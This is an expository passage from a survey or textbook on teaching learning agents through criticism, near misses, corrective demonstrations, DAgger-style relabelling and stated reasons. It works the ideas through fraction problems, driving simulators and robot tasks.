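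A run of correct answers is weak evidence that an agent has finished learning. An agent that fails on one problem in ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting ten randomly chosen problems in a row right. Teachers can get stronger evidence by choosing problems that differ from the earlier ones, but they have to know which differences matter.

AI2T's certainty scores are meant to help here by showing which of the agent's proposals are still uncertain. The researchers did not point them out, and only five of the ten participants noticed them. Four of those five trained fully correct agents in both subjects, compared with one of the five who did not notice. One participant said low scores on problems the agent had seemed to have learned kept them from stopping too soon. With so few people, though, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five, and more careful teachers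 may simply be more likely to notice the scores. Weitekamp and colleagues say a randomised experiment would give stronger evidence.

Teachers who have no such display must judge from what the agent does, which can mislead them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots, including some in which the robot did not learn from the teaching. In those studies, scripted movements, well-timed gaze and prompt responses were enough to make the robot seem to be adapting. People exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it, but this did not change what it did next.

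## Criticism and how marked mistakes narrow a rule

Marking an action as right can only rule out preconditions that are too narrow. An agent that multiplies where it should add has too broad a precondition for multiplying, so it needs a negative example, and the most direct way to provide one is to mark the mistake as wrong. How much a single "no" narrows the precondition depends on how closely the situation resembles those in which the action was right.

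### What one "no" removes

After the demonstrations of 4/5 × 8/3 and 5/7 × 3/7, six conditions might or might not have belonged to the rule, which left 64 candidate rules. Suppose the agent now multiplies the fractions in 1/9 + 1/3, which meets every condition except the one requiring a × sign, and the teacher clicks "no". The click eliminates the 32 rules that don't require the sign and leaves the 32 that do.

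The same reasoning works for any number of conditions. Let n conditions be open, and let the negative example fail k of them. A rule applies to the example only if it includes none of the k failed conditions, so it must consist entirely of the other n − k. There are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ such rules out of 2ⁿ, and the fraction eliminated is

**2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ**

When k is 1, the example eliminates half of the rules and shows that the failed condition belongs in the rule. When k is 5, it eliminates only 1 in 32. For instance, the agent might multiply at 9/4 + 1/6 with the conversion box already ticked. This problem fails the conditions about the sign, the left fraction, both denominators and the conversion box. A "no" eliminates 2 of the 64 rules, "always multiply" and "multiply when the answer boxes are empty". Each of the other 62 includes at least one of the five failed conditions, and the agent cannot tell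 from the click which one matters.

Marking a well-chosen mistake also corrects errors on problems the teacher never looked at. After the teacher rejected multiplication at 1/9 + 1/3, none of the remaining rules called for it at 1/2 + 1/4 or any other addition problem.

### Near misses

A near miss is a negative example that differs from the positive ones in a single relevant respect. The idea comes from Patrick Winston's work around 1970, which included the doctoral thesis *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. In *Lecture 15* of a later MIT course, Winston explains it with a program that learns what an arch is from toy blocks. The teacher first shows the program an arch, with two upright blocks supporting a third. The teacher then shows the same blocks with the third unsupported and says that this is not an arch. Only the support has changed, so the program records that the uprights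 *must* support the top. Next the teacher pushes the uprights together, and the program records, again from a single example, that they *must not* touch.

The method depends on a teacher who changes one thing at a time. Bundy, Silver and Plummer (1985), in *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs*, call a negative example with several possible explanations a *far miss*. They illustrate it with AMBER, Pat Langley's program for learning to produce simple English sentences. AMBER has correctly put "a" before "ball" and wrongly put it before "balls". If the two sentences differ only in whether the noun is singular, the mistake has one explanation. If the first sentence is also about the past and the second about the present, the program might conclude that "a" belongs only in sentences about the past.

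Bundy and colleagues list five ways to handle a far miss. A program can guess which difference matters and backtrack if the guess fails, create a separate rule for each difference, ask the teacher, ignore the example, or have the teacher order the examples so that far misses don't arise. AMBER created separate rules and relied on later criticism to demote the useless ones, while Winston's program relied on the teacher to order the examples.

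Giving the positive examples first helps because each one removes possible explanations. After the first demonstration, 4/5 × 8/3, all ten conditions were still open, and 1/9 + 1/3 failed four of them: the sign, the two conditions about even numerators, and the one about the size of the right fraction. A "no" at that point would have eliminated 1 in 16 rules. After the second demonstration, the same problem was a near miss, and a "no" eliminated half of the remaining rules.

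An agent that keeps the whole version space ends up with the same 32 rules in either order, because it doesn't have to choose one before seeing the second demonstration. The order matters for an agent that must choose one explanation at once. It can also matter when the precondition contains an "or". Bundy and colleagues warn that, in this case, giving all the positive examples first can itself lead some programs into error.

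Smith and Rosenbloom (1990), in *Incremental Non-Backtracking Focusing*, proved that for concepts whose feature values form trees of broader and narrower categories, if a set of examples is enough to determine the concept, then its positive examples and near misses are enough on their own. However, a teacher may not know which features the agent uses, and so may not recognise a near miss. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* describes a program, ALIGN, that searches its labelled examples for near misses instead of relying on the teacher. ALIGN recognised hand-drawn sketches and features on strategy-game maps better than a version without near misses.

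An agent's own mistakes also tend to become near misses as it improves. It acts only where its current rule applies, so once the rule includes most of the right conditions, any situation where it makes a mistake must also meet those conditions.

### Criticising a policy that has no explicit rules

Many robot policies contain no list of conditions, so a teacher's "no" has none to rule out. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007), in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, found a simple way to criticise one such policy. Their simulated robot had to intercept a moving ball. At each moment it looked up the most similar demonstrated situation and did what the expert had done there, a method known as nearest neighbour.

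Argall and colleagues gave each demonstrated situation a factor m, initially 1, and multiplied its distance from the current situation by m before choosing the nearest. The teacher watched the robot practise and marked the stretches where it did badly. For each marked action, the algorithm found the demonstration that had supplied it, at distance d, and raised its factor:

**new m = old m + 0.1/d, with the increase capped at 1**

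Suppose the nearest demonstration, at a distance of 0.20, leads the robot to turn left, and the next nearest, at 0.25, would lead it to turn right. The teacher marks the left turn as bad. The first demonstration's factor rises by 0.1/0.20 = 0.5, from 1 to 1.5, and its adjusted distance becomes 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30. The second demonstration is now nearer, so the robot will turn right next time.

Dividing the penalty by the distance keeps it small for demonstrations far from the robot's situation. If the robot copied a distant demonstration because none was closer, the mistake is mostly due to a gap in the data.

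With this kind of criticism, the robot learned to succeed more often than the teacher who had demonstrated the task. A policy that only copies its teacher is unlikely to outperform them, but criticism can improve it further because people can often recognise a bad interception even when they cannot perform a good one.

Argall and colleagues noticed that the penalty applies wherever the robot uses the demonstration, including places where following it was correct. Suppose that in another situation turning left is correct. The penalised demonstration, which leads to a left turn, is again 0.20 away, and a third demonstration, which leads to a right turn, is 0.28 away. Before the criticism, the robot turned left. Now the penalised demonstration counts as 0.30 away, so the robot turns right. The criticism has removed an over-generalisation on one side of the demonstration and created an over-specialisation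 on the other. In the fraction example, a "no" at 1/9 + 1/3 left the agent's correct multiplications unchanged because the rules could refer to the sign, but the robot's factor can only shrink the region where a demonstration is used, and it does so in every direction.

### Penalising a region instead of a demonstration

A recent method applies the penalty at the place where the robot went wrong. Bateman, Tyrrell and Zhu (2026), in *Addressing Ambiguity in Imitation Learning through Product of Experts based Negative Feedback*, consider a robot that must get past an obstacle. Some demonstrations go over it and others under it. A policy that blends them takes the path in between and hits the obstacle. Every demonstration was correct, but the policy has generalised from them to a path no expert would take.

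The policy is a probability distribution over the paths the robot might follow. When a run fails, a person marks it as a failure, and the algorithm fits a second distribution to that run alone, using the same method that it used for the demonstrations. It then multiplies the policy by a factor that is small where the failed run went and large elsewhere:

**new policy ∝ (U − μ · failed run) × old policy**

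U is a uniform distribution, and the result is rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. The mask μ, explained below, exempts parts of the path from the penalty. As written, the subtraction can go below zero where the failed run is concentrated, so an implementation has to scale or limit it. Each further failure adds another factor.

Bateman and colleagues multiply because one small factor is enough to make an option unlikely. In an invented example, the policy goes over the obstacle with probability 0.25, into it with 0.50 and under it with 0.25, and a failure gives the middle path a factor of 0.1 and the others a factor of 1. The products are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.25, so after rescaling the robot hits the obstacle 9% of the time. If the algorithm instead took the mean of the old policy and one that never used the middle path, the robot would still hit the obstacle 25% of the time.

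Most of a failed path is usually fine, since it starts from the same place as the successful ones and heads for the same goal. The mask protects these shared stretches from penalties. Bateman and colleagues divide the space into blocks and exempt any block that more than a set share of the demonstrations pass through. A threshold of 50% worked best overall. Without the mask, success fell dramatically because the penalties pushed the robot out of familiar regions into unfamiliar ones.

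Multiplying raised success faster than averaging or giving failed runs a negative weight in training. In a harder simulated task, a slalom with several gaps to choose from, the robot succeeded half the time after three rounds of feedback. Two of its successful runs used a central gap that no demonstration had used. The paper gives inconsistent figures for a real robot arm moving a small cube past a box. The section on the experiment reports a rise from 30% to 80% with three demonstrations, which fits the 50-point gain in the abstract, but the discussion reports a rise from 10% to 100% after five rounds. Each success rate comes from only ten runs, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

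The method also needs little storage, because it can discard the demonstrations and failed runs once it has updated the policy. Bateman and colleagues suggest that this could help in people's homes, where keeping recordings raises ethical concerns. They have tested the method only on moving past obstacles, where a mistake has a physical location. It is less clear what region to penalise when the mistake is putting the wrong knife in a dishwasher.

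### Mistakes that come back

In Bateman and colleagues' method, each criticism remains as a factor in the product. Corrections are less likely to last when an agent relearns its precondition after every example, because a later example can bring back a mistake that an earlier one corrected (error recurrence).

Suppose an agent uses an ordinary decision tree and has seen only correct multiplications, so it multiplies everywhere, including at 2/9 + 5/9. The teacher then marks multiplication wrong at 1/9 + 1/3. Testing whether the sign is × now separates the examples perfectly, but so does testing whether the left numerator is even. The program chooses between the two tests at random and picks the sign, so the agent stops multiplying at 2/9 + 5/9. Next, the teacher confirms a correct multiplication at 4/9 × 2/5. Both tests still fit, and the program chooses again, this time picking the numerator.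 The agent therefore multiplies at 2/9 + 5/9 again, even though all the teacher's feedback was correct and the latest example confirmed a correct step.

The teacher may never notice that the mistake has returned, because it now occurs in a kind of problem they have already moved on from, and the current problem gives them no reason to go back. Repeating the problems already graded wouldn't reveal it either, because the new tree classifies all of them correctly. Weitekamp and colleagues point out that the teacher then misses the chance to give the negative example that would have corrected it.

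They measured how often this happens on the difficult artificial data used to test STAND, the algorithm that keeps many possible trees. The figures are average rates each time the learner was refitted, on cases it had not trained on. A *false positive* is a case where the rule applies but shouldn't, and a *false negative* is a case where it should apply but doesn't.

| Learner | Final accuracy | Returning false positives | Returning false negatives |
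|---|---|---|---|
| STAND with shrinkage | 92.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Decision tree | 88.6% | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| XGBoost | 84.8% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Random forest | 56.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| VSSM | 55.5% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

False positives recurred less than a third as often with STAND as with the decision tree. STAND keeps tied tests instead of picking one at random, so its answer doesn't depend on that choice. The recurring false negatives matter less because they are easier for a teacher to notice. In the last row, VSSM, a version-space method that allows for "or", hardly ever repeated a corrected mistake but was right only slightly more than half the time, so recurrence has to be read together with accuracy.

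Mistakes can return for a different reason in an agent built on a language model, where the record of a failed action may just be text that the model reads before its next attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. It defines the *corrective gain* of a failure as the log-probability of the action before the failure is recorded minus its log-probability afterwards. If the probability falls, the gain is positive and the criticism has worked. If the probability rises, the gain is negative, which the paper calls *feedback inversion*. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30, for example, gives a gain of ln 0.20 − ln 0.30 = −0.41. The record marks the action as a failure, but it also repeats the action's exact wording. If the model tends to copy what it has read, recording the failure can therefore make it more likely to repeat the action than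 if nothing had been recorded.

### Which step to blame

The discussion so far assumes that the criticism is attached to the action that was wrong. AI2T makes this easy by having the teacher grade each proposed step. When a teacher can see only that a whole run has failed, a person or program has to work out where it went wrong. If a correct multiplication is marked wrong by mistake, every rule that applies there is eliminated, including the right one.

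Rule-learning programs of the 1970s and 1980s usually compared a run with an *ideal trace*, an ordered list of the rules that should have fired. As Bundy and colleagues describe it, the first rule that departs from the list is treated as faulty, and the rules that fired before it gain positive examples. The list is hard to obtain. In one program it came from a separate component that already had the correct rules, which Bundy and colleagues dismiss as ad hoc scaffolding.

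To find a faulty rule, Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System needed the user only to answer questions about particular facts, not to inspect the rules. It started from a false conclusion and worked backwards through the inferences that had produced it. If AMBER's rules had led to "a balls", the system could ask whether the event was one to describe, whether the balls were its object, and whether the balls were to be described. All three are true, so the faulty rule must be "put *a* before the object you are describing", which takes these true premises to a false conclusion.

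When a teacher judges a moving robot or a video game, the behaviour is already over by the time they press a button. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, had a person watch recordings of a simulated agent and mark its behaviour as good or bad. To account for reaction time, the algorithm spread each mark over the preceding 600 milliseconds.

Their method trains a policy on a mixture of good and flawed recordings, using the marks to reduce the probability of bad actions. In a simulated swimming task, where the agent had to stay below a speed limit, the method cut the share of steps over the limit by up to 98%. A program generated the marks in that task from the violations, so they were more accurate than a person's would be. In the navigation tasks, where a person did the marking, removing the positive marks made almost no difference. Poole and Lee think negative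 marks matter most at the points where a flawed run leaves the right path. The marks also have to cover enough of the data. When only a fifth of the flawed navigation recordings had any marks, the policy did barely better than one trained without them.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) argues that penalising every step of a failed run throws away the parts that were correct. Its system, CHALIDE, groups behaviour into strategies, looks for the points where a failed run diverges from them, and penalises only those points.

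Failed runs by language-model agents can be harder still, because they may contain hundreds of steps and the mistake may show only at the end. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labelling the decisive step by hand is expensive and the right label is often ambiguous. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one of its examples, a team of agents has to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieves the correct table at step 12. Another misreads it at step 16 and leaves out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answers five instead of six. A teacher who marked the final answer would be criticising a step that only reported the result of the earlier misreading.

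DeFA uses a language model to map which steps relied on earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Deng and colleagues tested it on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs with human-annotated errors. DeFA identified the exact step where the error occurred in 52.7% of runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model just read the whole run and 43.5% for the best competing method. On a second collection, in which researchers had planted the errors, it reached 80.3%. These are large improvements, but an agent that learned from DeFA's output on the first collection would penalise the wrong step nearly half the time.

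### What criticism cannot supply

Even a perfectly placed criticism only narrows a rule. The click at 1/9 + 1/3 cut the remaining rules from 64 to 32, but the share that would multiply at 1/2 × 3/4, where multiplying is right, stayed at a quarter (16 of 64 before, 8 of 32 after). In Winston's terms, near misses always specialise a rule and only examples generalise it, so a teacher who only criticises may end up with an agent that does very little.

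Criticism also can't make up for a feature that the agent lacks. If the agent couldn't see the sign, 1/9 + 1/3 would meet all five of the remaining conditions. Then k would be 0, the fraction of rules eliminated would be 2⁰ = 1, and the teacher's "no" would delete every rule. Losing every rule shows that something is wrong, but not what. Bundy and colleagues list the other possible causes, including a mislabelled example, a precondition containing an "or" and a wrong guess after a far miss. If the agent can see the relevant feature but it always appears with a spurious one, as in the *Humans* game, criticism may change the agent's behaviour without changing its concept.

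The largest gap in this feedback is that a bad mark doesn't identify the correct action. With Poole and Lee's settings, a bad mark divides the probability of the marked action by 10, and rescaling shares out what it loses among the other actions. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 60%, straight on with 30% and right with 10%, and the teacher marks "left" as bad. The new targets are 13%, 65% and 22%. Most of the lost probability goes to "straight on" because the policy already favoured it over "right", although the mark is no evidence for either. If the correct action was "right", the agent is now more likely to go straight on, which is also wrong, and the teacher will have to criticise it again.

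Poole and Lee therefore assume that the policy already gives some probability to everything the teacher would want. In their navigation tasks, marks helped more when the flawed recordings contained more of the wanted behaviour. In one task, the agent had to cross the middle of the area, which many of the flawed recordings also did for part of the way, and marks cut the share of steps that broke the rules by up to 92%. In the other, the agent had to follow two edges, which the flawed recordings rarely did, and marks cut that share by up to 67%.

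## Relabelling with the action that should have been taken

A teacher can respond to a mistake by supplying the right action, which criticism alone does not provide. Chernova and Veloso designed a method called Corrective Demonstration to do this when their agents made mistakes confidently, without asking for help.

### Correcting a decision after the fact

People usually correct an agent only after it has made a mistake. Someone watching a simulated car approach the vehicle ahead sees the mistake only after the car has failed to change lanes, when there may no longer be room to do so. Telling the agent what to do next would not teach it what it should have done a moment earlier.

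Corrective Demonstration avoids this by storing the situation in which the agent chose an action, whenever the agent acts on its own. While the agent carries out the action, it keeps checking whether the teacher has supplied a different one. If so, the agent pairs the teacher's action with the stored situation, not the current one, adds the pair to its training data and retrains. In the car's case, the new example pairs the view before the mistake with "move into the passing lane".

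Chernova and Veloso's car can go forward, left or right, so a teacher who says "left" rather than "not forward" saves it from having to choose between the two remaining actions. The saving grows with the number of actions. With ten, a teacher who could only criticise might have to reject nine before the agent found the right one.

In the fraction problem, relabelling 1/9 + 1/3 with "tick the conversion box" narrows the multiplication rule only as much as a plain "no" would, but it also gives the conversion rule a positive example. If this is the conversion rule's first example, the agent learns to convert at 1/9 + 1/3 but not where else to convert.

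### The driving experiment

Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing demonstrations in a driving simulator. The road has three lanes and a shoulder on each side. The agent's car travels at a fixed 60 mph, so it has to change lanes to get past the other cars, which travel at 20 to 40 mph. The agent's inputs are its current lane and a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest car in each of the three traffic lanes. Every agent started with the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of driving.

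| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher picked them in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The agent asked, using one hand-set threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The agent asked, using several automatic thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The agent asked and the teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

The collision rate is the share of time steps in which the car was touching another car. A car that drove straight down the middle lane and hit everything in it would score 30%.

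All five agents ended up using the lanes much as the teacher did. The remaining collisions typically happened when an agent pulled in too close to another car and touched its bumper. A teacher choosing demonstrations in advance had to guess which ones would prevent this, and more data sometimes made the agent perform worse for a while. After 600 demonstrations, that teacher's agent had a collision rate of 38.8%, higher than if it had just driven straight.

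Learning from corrections alone took about 150 fewer demonstrations than the combined method, because the combined agent often asked about situations it would have handled correctly anyway. But the corrections-only agent had to make mistakes in order to learn, and it had 278 collisions during training, against 188 for the agent that could also ask. On a real road, the additional collisions would matter far more than 150 extra key presses.

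In the combined method, 83% of the demonstrations came from the agent's requests. By the end, the agent rarely requested them, and corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations.

The only teacher was one of the two researchers, who knew exactly how the algorithm worked. For the corrections-only agent, the simulator also ran at two frames per second instead of five, so that the teacher could correct it accurately. Each test lasted 1,000 time steps, a little over three minutes at normal speed, so a rate of 0% does not show that the agent would never hit anything.

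### DAgger and the cost of leaving the demonstrated path

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a mathematical reason for labelling the situations that an agent gets itself into. Suppose an agent has learned only from demonstrations, and chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations an expert meets. The task lasts T steps. One mistake can take the agent somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most about Tε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach

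**Tε × T = T²ε**

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, a run would contain 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the agent trains on the recordings.
2. The agent attempts the task itself and records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
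4. The agent adds the labels to all its earlier data, retrains on everything, and returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can also control the agent some of the time, so a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. Unlike Corrective Demonstration, DAgger collects a label for every situation, including those where the agent acted correctly.

The improved bound depends on how easily an expert could recover from the agent's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε *in the situations its own actions lead to* costs at most uTε more than the expert. With u = 2, this is 0.2 in the example above. DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound to within a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. If a mistake can't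 be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no longer an improvement.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert steering a kart around a track floating in space. Training on more of the expert's laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad position on the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training, and never fell off after 15.

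In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained only on demonstrations from an expert planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations included no examples of what to do right beside one, and the agent kept taking an action that suited open ground. DAgger corrected this error because the agent's own attempts put Mario beside the obstacle, where the expert could label the correct action.

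### When demonstrations alone are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation need not be fundamentally worse than interactive learning. For years, researchers had taken the T² bound as evidence that it was.

They count whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the agent follows the expert's path until the first time they disagree. An agent that would disagree with the expert somewhere in 1% of the expert's runs will therefore also depart from the expert in 1% of its own runs, and it can lose at most the whole reward in those. The quadratic growth in lost reward came from starting with an error rate per step, since an error rate of 0.1% per step can put a mistake in nearly 10% of 100-step runs.

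The brake-light policy's measured agreement with the driver depends heavily on whether we count frames or recordings. The policy matched the driver in 998 of 1,000 frames but disagreed with the driver in every recording that included braking.

Foster and colleagues proved that training with the logarithmic loss, the standard choice for language models, keeps the share of runs containing a disagreement low however long the task is. With n demonstrations, a finite set of |Π| candidate policies and a maximum total reward of R, the agent loses at most

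**8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n**

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,024 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is about 8.5% of the maximum reward, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward, R itself grows with the length of the task, so the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on this for every set of policies.

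The result holds only if one of the candidate policies is the expert's own and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural policies do. If it learned a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth in error could return and DAgger could help. The guarantee also applies only to tasks from the same source as the demonstrations, so it doesn't cover an agent that learned from a worksheet of multiplication problems and is then asked to add 1/9 and 1/3.

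Interaction may still help a learner that can't represent the expert's policy, or one that finds the expert's early behaviour hard to copy but can easily recover from its mistakes. Foster and colleagues also construct a case in which one situation, never visited by the expert, would reveal the right policy at once. An agent that deliberately went there could learn from a handful of episodes, while plain imitation and DAgger would both miss it. They call these examples somewhat contrived, but the last resembles an ordinary case, the addition problem that nobody would include on a multiplication worksheet.

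Foster and colleagues compared methods by the number of complete runs the expert had to label. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) object to this measure and count single labels instead, using a version of DAgger that asks for just one per attempt. They prove that this version has a better guarantee than plain imitation if an interactive label costs much less than R/μ times as much as a demonstrated one, where R is the most reward a run can earn and μ is the most reward lost in recovering from a mistake. For example, if a run can earn 1,000 points and a mistake loses at most 10, interactive labels must cost well under 100 times as much as demonstrated ones. In four simulated robot tasks, their method often needed far fewer labels to reach a given performance, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks and the experts were trained networks rather than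 people.

Robot control adds another difficulty because an agent can't match a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert acts smoothly and the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. This is a worst case for simple policies, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth when they trained a simulated walking robot. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem, as did representing the policy with a diffusion model. They also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these remedies. But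 if the system is unstable, no method that uses only demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in every case.

### Letting the person take the controls

In DAgger's original form, a person has to say what they would do while the agent keeps control. This is awkward for a driver, whose steering has no effect on the car. In a variant, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The algorithm records what they do until they hand back control, then adds it to the training data.

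In a takeover, the recording begins once the agent is already in trouble, so the agent learns how to get out. Unlike Corrective Demonstration, a takeover leaves the earlier choice that caused the trouble with its old label, or with none.

Malato, Jehkonen and Hautamäki (2022), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation*, point out another weakness. Corrections are added to a dataset that may be much larger, so the old examples can outweigh them. In their experiment on finding a cave in Minecraft, the corrections for HG-DAgger enlarged the dataset by only about 10%. Their own method trains the agent on each correction alone, as soon as it is given, and then discards the correction.

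The agent trained only on demonstrations got stuck for very long periods in 14 of the 20 test games. The agent trained with HG-DAgger had many short collisions but few long ones, and the one trained with the new method had few of either. All the test games began from the same place. Training on isolated corrections may also erase what the agent already knew. Malato and colleagues recommend making such corrections sparingly and carefully.

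Takeovers remain in use with much larger policies. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot controlled by a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. An operator watches the robot fold different kinds of garment, takes full control whenever it enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, and guides it back to a valid one.

People's corrections can be consistent in some dimensions and arbitrary in others. Someone guiding a peg into a hole may always lower it to the same depth but approach from a different side each time. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how much that correction would vary along each dimension. It then weights each dimension by the inverse of its variance. If corrections vary by about 1 millimetre in height and 10 millimetres sideways, the variances are 1 and 100, so height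 counts 100 times as much. The policy therefore stays close to the person's corrections in the dimensions where they are consistent, and reinforcement learning has more freedom in the others.

### When the teacher's label is wrong

A wrong correction can do more damage than a wrong criticism. If a teacher mistakenly relabels a correct multiplication as "convert first", the multiplication rule gets an incorrect negative example and the conversion rule gets an incorrect positive one.

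Some labelling errors are regular enough to predict. People labelling a moving car's steering may turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and react too late or too early. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues tried to measure these habits and correct for them. Each participant first gave corrections on a set of prerecorded drives for which a planning program had worked out the right steering. A network learned to summarise each person's habits as a short list of numbers, and to predict the difference between their label and the right one. For example, if someone who habitually oversteers turns the wheel to 130 degrees, the network might predict a difference of −30, and the label would be stored as 100. The network also uses the labels just before and after each moment, which lets it compensate for slow reactions.

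Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people and tested it on another 42, who each taught a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. In the calibration drives, the adjusted labels were 37.6% closer to the right steering than the originals. The resulting agents reached the ball 2.1 times as often as agents trained with ordinary DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained by plain imitation. The advantage over DAgger was greater for people whose corrections tended to come later.

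The participants were mostly students, and the test resembled the drives used for calibration. Schrum and colleagues also assume that a person's habits stay the same, though they expect habits to change over longer periods. Measuring how somebody steers also wouldn't reveal a mistaken belief about the task. For example, a householder who doesn't know that the red-handled knife rusts will label it "dishwasher" without hesitation.

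### Relabelling the goal instead of the action

*Hindsight relabelling* sounds similar but needs no teacher. It keeps the recorded situation and action and replaces the goal, whereas a human correction replaces the action. If a robot sets out for point B and ends up at point C, the algorithm stores the run as a successful demonstration of how to reach C.

Suppose, by analogy, that the fraction agent answers 1/9 + 1/3 with 1/27. Hindsight relabelling would label this as a correct answer to 1/9 × 1/3. The new label is accurate and may improve the agent's multiplication, but the agent never learns that it got the addition wrong.

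Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, show that relabelling runs with the goals they reached can entrench a bias. Before training, they biased agents towards moving right, whatever the goal. Each rightward run then counted as a success for some goal on the right, so an agent that learned only from relabelled runs never lost the bias.

Their remedy still counts each run as a success for the place it reached, but also counts it against the agent's actions if that place is far from the original goal. A second network estimates this distance without a human by learning which situations tend to occur within a few steps of each other in the same run. With this added negative feedback, the agents recovered from the rightward bias and did almost as well as unbiased ones.

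In a navigation task with an obstacle, agents trained only on relabelled successes got stuck, and agents trained only on negative feedback improved slowly. Agents trained on both did best. But the negative feedback applies to the whole failed run, with more weight on later steps, so it can penalise correct actions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on goals that an agent could recognise from its observations. The method can detect that an agent missed B, but not that its owner would have objected to the route.

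### Corrections compared with other feedback

Corrections can also train a reward model. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving:

- ratings of a stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- choices between two stretches
- demonstrations
- corrections, which replace a stretch with a better one from the same starting point
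- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations and actions
- choices between two such groups

The reward model learns to score the corrected stretch above the original rather than to copy the corrected action. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour that scores well.

No type of feedback worked best in every environment. The two types that used groups generally gave the best results, while demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. Reward models trained on corrections and demonstrations agreed less with the true reward than the others did, but agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the resulting agents performed. In one environment, a humanoid robot came close to expert performance with a reward model that agreed poorly with the true one.

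Moderate errors in the feedback sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between almost equally good options. Averaging the reward models for all six kinds of feedback matched the best single model for a simulated running robot, but did no better than the average single model for a walking one.

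Programs generated all the feedback, 10,000 examples of each kind, using trained networks and the true reward. A person could rate a stretch of robot movement in seconds but might need several minutes to show a better one. The comparison therefore indicates what a reward model can learn from each kind of feedback, but not which kind makes the best use of a teacher's time.

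## Corrections that state the reason

Relabelling 1/9 + 1/3 with "tick the conversion box" gives the agent the right action, but not the reason multiplying was wrong. A teacher who says "you only multiply the numerators when there is a × sign" supplies the condition missing from the agent's rule. After the first demonstration, 4/5 × 8/3, the agent had 1,024 candidate rules. A plain "no" at 1/9 + 1/3 would eliminate only 64 of them, while the teacher's explanation would eliminate the 512 that don't require the sign. The explanation would eliminate the same rules at any other problem where the agent multiplied wrongly, so the teacher doesn't need to find a near miss.

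A stated reason can also point the agent to a feature it has been missing. If the agent had no feature for the sign, a "no" alone could leave it with no rules at all. Given the reason, the agent would know what to look for, though it would still have to learn what a × looks like.

### Working out what the teacher meant

Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, built an agent that has to learn both a set of rules and the words a teacher uses to state them. The agent stacks ten coloured blocks into a tower. It starts with the information that the tower must obey some rules, but without the rules themselves or any colour words. It receives each block's colour as three numbers. When it places a block that makes a correct tower impossible, a simulated teacher says, for example, "No, put red blocks on blue blocks."

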